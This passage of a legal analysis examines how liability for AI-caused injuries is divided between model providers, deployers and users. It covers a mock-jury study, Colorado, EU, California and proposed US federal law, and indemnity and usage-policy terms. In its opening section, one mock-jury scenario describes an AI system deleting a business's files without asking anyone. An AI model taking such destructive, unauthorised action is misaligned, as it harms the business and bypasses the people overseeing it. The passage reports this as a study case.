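Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI without much risk that jurors would invent fault. Their evidence supports this, but less strongly than the low crossing rate suggests. For the rule that starts at 51% fault, the confidence interval runs from a 1.3-point decrease to a 14.9-point increase, so a substantial effect is possible. Many verdicts were also far from a threshold, so those participants had little reason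 to adjust them. In addition, real jurors deliberate together. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue's earlier study of actual verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where doing so barred any payment. That study was observational, so something else about those states may explain the difference.

The few people who crossed a threshold didn't mention the money. Those who gave reasons often relied on a new argument or assumption. In one case, a man with kidney disease followed an AI diet plan and fasted on the advice of a friend, whom he had never told about his condition. One participant initially assigned no fault to the company, partly because the plan told people with kidney problems to see a doctor. After learning about joint and several liability, this participant raised the company's share to 10% and wondered whether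 it could have trained the system "to ask in several ways if any pre-existing conditions exist".

That is a layperson's proposal for a duty to ask for missing context. But before learning any rule, 91% of participants in a group of 54 had put no fault on the company in this case. They had read that the diet plan was safe and that fasting caused the injury, so their verdicts don't show whether jurors think a warning can replace a question. In another case, an AI system deleted a business's files without asking. One participant put 65% of the fault on the system because it hadn't checked with anyone, and put no separate fault on the company that built it.

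In the experiment, the model provider and the deployer are one company. Nguyen and colleagues reason that two corporations can divide the liability by contract, but A&O Shearman warns that an application developer may be unable to recover its losses from the model's developer. Without such a contract, a jury might have to decide each company's share. The experiment doesn't show whether jurors would put more blame on the pharmacy whose name was on the screen or on the company that trained the model.

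## What do statutes and contracts say about the division?

A few legislatures have begun to write rules for dividing losses between the company that makes an AI system and the company that uses it, and companies also divide losses in advance by contract. A statute can give the man with nitroglycerin a claim or take one away, whereas a contract between the pharmacy chain and its model provider mostly determines which company bears the cost after one of them has paid him.

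### Colorado divides fault, but only for discrimination

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on May 14, 2026. It replaces a broader AI law from 2024, which had no rule for dividing liability between developers and deployers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

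Colorado's statute covers automated systems that materially influence a "consequential decision" about someone, such as whether they get a job, a loan or health care. If the decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination law, a court divides liability between the developer and the deployer in proportion to their fault. The statute doesn't create joint and several liability, but leaves any that already exists in place.

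Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to decide which patients get early appointments, and the system unlawfully puts disabled patients last. A patient wins $100,000, and the court assigns 70% of the fault to the clinic and 30% to the developer, so the developer owes $30,000. The developer would owe nothing if the clinic had used the system in a way the developer never intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for.

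The developer can't use its contract to pass the $30,000 back to the clinic. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's liability, and Colorado voids an indemnity that protects a company from the consequences of its own discriminatory acts. A developer can still enforce one for a use it never intended if it gave deployers the documentation that the statute requires. Both companies can also buy insurance.

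None of this applies to the man with nitroglycerin, because he had a heart attack and has no discrimination claim, and a reply of "50 mg" isn't a decision about his access to health care. The statute also excludes many systems that answer consumers' questions in ordinary language, if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. It doesn't change product liability law, so a Colorado court would divide liability for his loss under the state's existing rules.

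Colorado's documentation rules require developers to tell deployers about a system's known limitations and to notify them of material updates within a reasonable time. A pharmacy chain with shops in Colorado would usually be exempt, because the state largely exempts companies covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and contractors that serve them. If the rules did apply, they would be useful to him, because the developer might have to warn the chain that the model doesn't reliably ask about other medicines, and notify it again if an update made the problem worse.

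The definition of a developer also gives model providers a reason not to find out how others use their models. A company that makes a component isn't a developer if someone builds the component into a covered system without the company's actual knowledge.

### In Europe, the application is a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The published text set the start date a day later, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports a correction. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable when defective products cause death, injury, property damage or the loss of private data, but not when they cause purely financial loss.

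Suppose that the man and the pharmacy chain are both in Germany, since the directive wouldn't apply to an American who used an American pharmacy's app. The directive treats AI systems as products, whether they run on a phone or in the cloud, so his lawyers wouldn't have to argue about whether software is a product, as lawyers still do in the United States.

However, information is not a product under the directive, whose introduction gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. The chain could argue that "50 mg" is information, and that it is accurate. It could cite a 2021 ruling under the old rules, in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim over a health column in an Austrian newspaper. A reader was hurt after the column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes.

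The man has a better argument than that reader because he is complaining about how the software behaves, and a newspaper can't check anything before it gives advice. The directive's introduction recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution", and an application that gives a dose without first checking for nitrates arguably does so. The chain would reply that the application only supplied words, and courts will have to decide where to draw the line between behaviour and information.

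If the application is a product, it is defective if it isn't as safe as the public at large can expect, given its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A manufacturer can't make a defective product safe just by listing every conceivable side effect, so a general notice to consult a doctor would be a poor defence. But the existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect, so the man couldn't rely only on the fact that researchers have trained models to ask more questions.

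He would still have to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its role in his injury, is likely. The companies can then try to prove the opposite. These rules help with evidence about a model's inner workings, but much less with whether he would have answered a question truthfully, which isn't a technical matter.

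### Two manufacturers and one missing question

The pharmacy chain would be a manufacturer, because it built the application and put its name on it. It would also be liable for a defect in any component it chose to include, so it couldn't defend itself against the man's claim by blaming the model.

The model provider would be the manufacturer of a component. It is liable if its model is defective and made the application defective. It has a defence if it can prove that the problem came from the application's design or the chain's instructions. This resembles the American component parts rule, but here the provider has to prove its defence. If the chain instructed the model in its system prompt to reply only with a dose, the defence should succeed. If the chain instructed the model to ask about nitrates and it didn't, the defence would probably fail.

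Manufacturers can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect comes from software still within their control, including updates. If the provider updates its model and the application stops asking about nitrates, the provider would be responsible for its update. The chain probably would be too, because a manufacturer's control extends to other companies' updates that it has authorised or agreed to. A chain that accepts automatic updates without retesting its application is therefore taking a considerable risk.

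A chain that downloads a model and retrains it may also make a *substantial modification*. A company that makes one outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies the result becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. It must also create a hazard, change the nature of a hazard or increase the risk. Retraining a model on curt customer-service chats until it stops asking about medicines could qualify.

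The provider's position after such retraining is less clear. If its licence allows customers to retrain the model, it has arguably authorised the modification, which could keep the modified model within its control. The directive doesn't specify how detailed the authorisation must be. The chain is liable for its own application either way, so this affects only whether the man can also sue the provider. He can't use the directive against a maker of free, open-source software who developed and supplied it outside any commercial activity.

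### Paying the man first

When both companies are liable, the man can collect the whole award from either of them. Neither can reduce what it owes him by contract or because his doctor or pharmacist also failed to ask, but his own fault can reduce the award. If the provider is outside the EU, he can also claim against the company that imported the model or the provider's authorised representative in the EU.

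The company that pays him can then claim against the other under national law. The directive sets no percentages, so a German court would have to work out the shares much as an American jury would.

The directive lets a company that builds a small software maker's product into its own agree in advance not to seek repayment from that maker if the software turns out to be defective. EU rules generally define a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, counting linked companies. The leading model providers are far too big to qualify. The directive doesn't expressly address waivers for larger companies, so a large provider that wants one would have to rely on national contract law.

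### The AI Act and a withdrawn directive

The EU's AI Act regulates companies but doesn't itself provide compensation for people they injure. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation about what the models can and can't do. A company also takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or creates it by adapting an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose.

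The pharmacy chain's application could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. In that case, if it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the man suffered, a court would have to presume that it was defective. He may have to wait for this, since a later package of amendments delayed a core part of the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

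The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, mainly to help people prove fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The revised product liability rules already treat AI and chargers much alike when they cause physical injuries. The withdrawn proposal would have mattered more for harms that those rules don't cover, such as discrimination.

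Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That is a reasonable argument against more regulation of how companies build AI, but it doesn't tell an injured person whom to sue. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discussed the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain in an interview for Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

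### Some countries will be late

EU countries must put the product liability directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress.

Germany's parliament later scheduled a vote on a new product liability law for October 8 (Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from that week, announced that the law had passed. The new rules cover apps and AI systems from December 9, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue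 Produkthaftung*.

The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A man in Berlin could use the new rules straight away, but a man in Vienna might have to rely on existing Austrian law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

If the chain launched the application in November 2026, the old rules continue to apply to it. But a substantial modification makes it a new product, and according to the directive's introduction, such a modification can come from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. The chain could therefore bring the application under the new rules by replacing the underlying model in 2027.

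The directive is meant to make the rules the same everywhere, but some differences will remain. Manufacturers usually have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland will still not allow this defence, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering. The defence would be of little help to the chain in either country, because the danger of nitrates is on the drug's label.

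### California removes an excuse

California has taken a much smaller step with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

If the man sued in California, neither the chain nor the provider could defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously when it failed to ask about nitrates. Both could still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). For example, the chain could blame the provider's training, and the provider could blame the chain's system prompt. The statute doesn't set their shares of liability or require anyone to ask about missing context.

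California's rule fits the mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which many people at first put some of the fault on the AI system itself. Under the rule, a company can't use the AI's share of the fault to argue that the victim should bear that part of the loss. The rule doesn't specify how jurors should redistribute that share among the people and companies involved.

### A federal bill that would start with the developer

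The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would go much further. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) shows no progress beyond committee. Like the RISE Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises about their products, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer only if it had substantially modified the product, or had intentionally misused it and thereby caused the harm. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request, as long as the developer was before the court and able to pay.

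In the sildenafil case, the chain's system prompt is probably not a substantial modification, because the bill excludes changes that the developer authorised or reasonably anticipated, and the provider expects customers to write system prompts. The chain could then leave the case, even though it knew that people would ask about medicines and could easily have added a question about nitrates. If the court also found the model to be a sound general tool, the man might recover nothing from either company.

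However, the chain might also count as a developer, which would prevent it from escaping liability as a deployer. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. The application is arguably an AI system in its own right, and the chain designed it. Legislators could resolve this by stating in the bill whether an application built on someone else's model is a separate product.

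If the provider were insolvent or out of the court's reach, the chain would be liable in its place. The chain could then claim the money back from the provider, though it might recover little. If both had contributed to the harm, each would be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is confusing because it seems to combine joint and several liability with several-only liability.

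The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections. It would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to a deployer, which would challenge common practice in software contracts.

### What a contract can move

Suppose again that the man wins $900,000 in the United States. The chain's share is $600,000 and the provider's is $300,000. Both companies can pay, and he can collect the full amount from either. The table uses invented figures to show what each company would ultimately pay under different contract terms.

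| Term between the companies | He collects from the chain | He collects from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| No term on liability | Chain $600,000, provider $300,000 | Chain $600,000, provider $300,000 |
| Provider owes the chain at most $50,000 | Chain $850,000, provider $50,000 | Chain $600,000, provider $300,000 |
| Chain indemnifies the provider in full | Chain $900,000, provider nothing | Chain $900,000, provider nothing |

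He gets $900,000 in every case. The cap in the second row limits only what the provider owes the chain, so it makes a large difference if the chain pays him first and none if the provider does. This assumes the cap covers claims to share a court award, which depends on its wording. A full indemnity protects the provider whichever company he collects from, but only while the chain can pay.

An indemnity also changes who has a reason to prevent the injury. Under the third row, the provider saves nothing by training its model to ask about nitrates, unless it fears that the chain will become insolvent or that it will lose customers over the bad publicity. A full indemnity reduces the provider's share to zero, whereas the 20% share in the earlier example gave it a reason to act. A chain with enough bargaining power could insist on a narrower indemnity that excludes the model's failures to follow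 clear instructions.

### What a usage policy does

Usage policies can matter as much as caps and indemnities. In late 2025, OpenAI's policies barred customers from providing tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's required a qualified professional to review medical guidance in consumer products before it reached the user. If the chain had accepted a term like Anthropic's, it would have breached that term by letting the application name a dose without a pharmacist reviewing the reply.

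The provider could then cut off the chain's access or claim damages for breach of contract. It could also use the breach in court as evidence that the chain was more to blame. But the man never agreed to the policy and probably never saw it, so the policy can't take away his claim against the provider.

The same policy would have a different effect under each statute. Colorado's rule protects a developer from liability for uses it didn't intend, but only in discrimination cases. Under the AI LEAD Act, an intentional breach of the policy could make the chain liable as a developer. The EU directive takes account of reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use, so a ban that many customers visibly ignore might not help the provider much.

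### Terms for the user

If the man clicked to accept terms when he opened the chain's application, he has his own terms with the chain. They may describe the application's replies as general information, limit the chain's liability, or send disputes to arbitration. An arbitration clause changes where he brings his claim, and a limit on liability may reduce what he can win.

US courts don't enforce every such limit. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission, partly because patients need the service and can't bargain over its terms. The man could argue that a pharmacy's advice about medicines is similar. The chain would reply that he could have telephoned a pharmacist instead of using a chat application.

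Under English law, a business can't use its terms to exclude liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The EU directive goes further and invalidates any term that limits a manufacturer's liability to an injured person under the directive, whether or not the manufacturer was negligent.

These protections are much weaker when the user loses only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. If an agent makes a bad payment because it never asked about a customer's overdraft, the EU directive gives the customer no claim, and who pays could depend on the contract terms unless another law overrides them.
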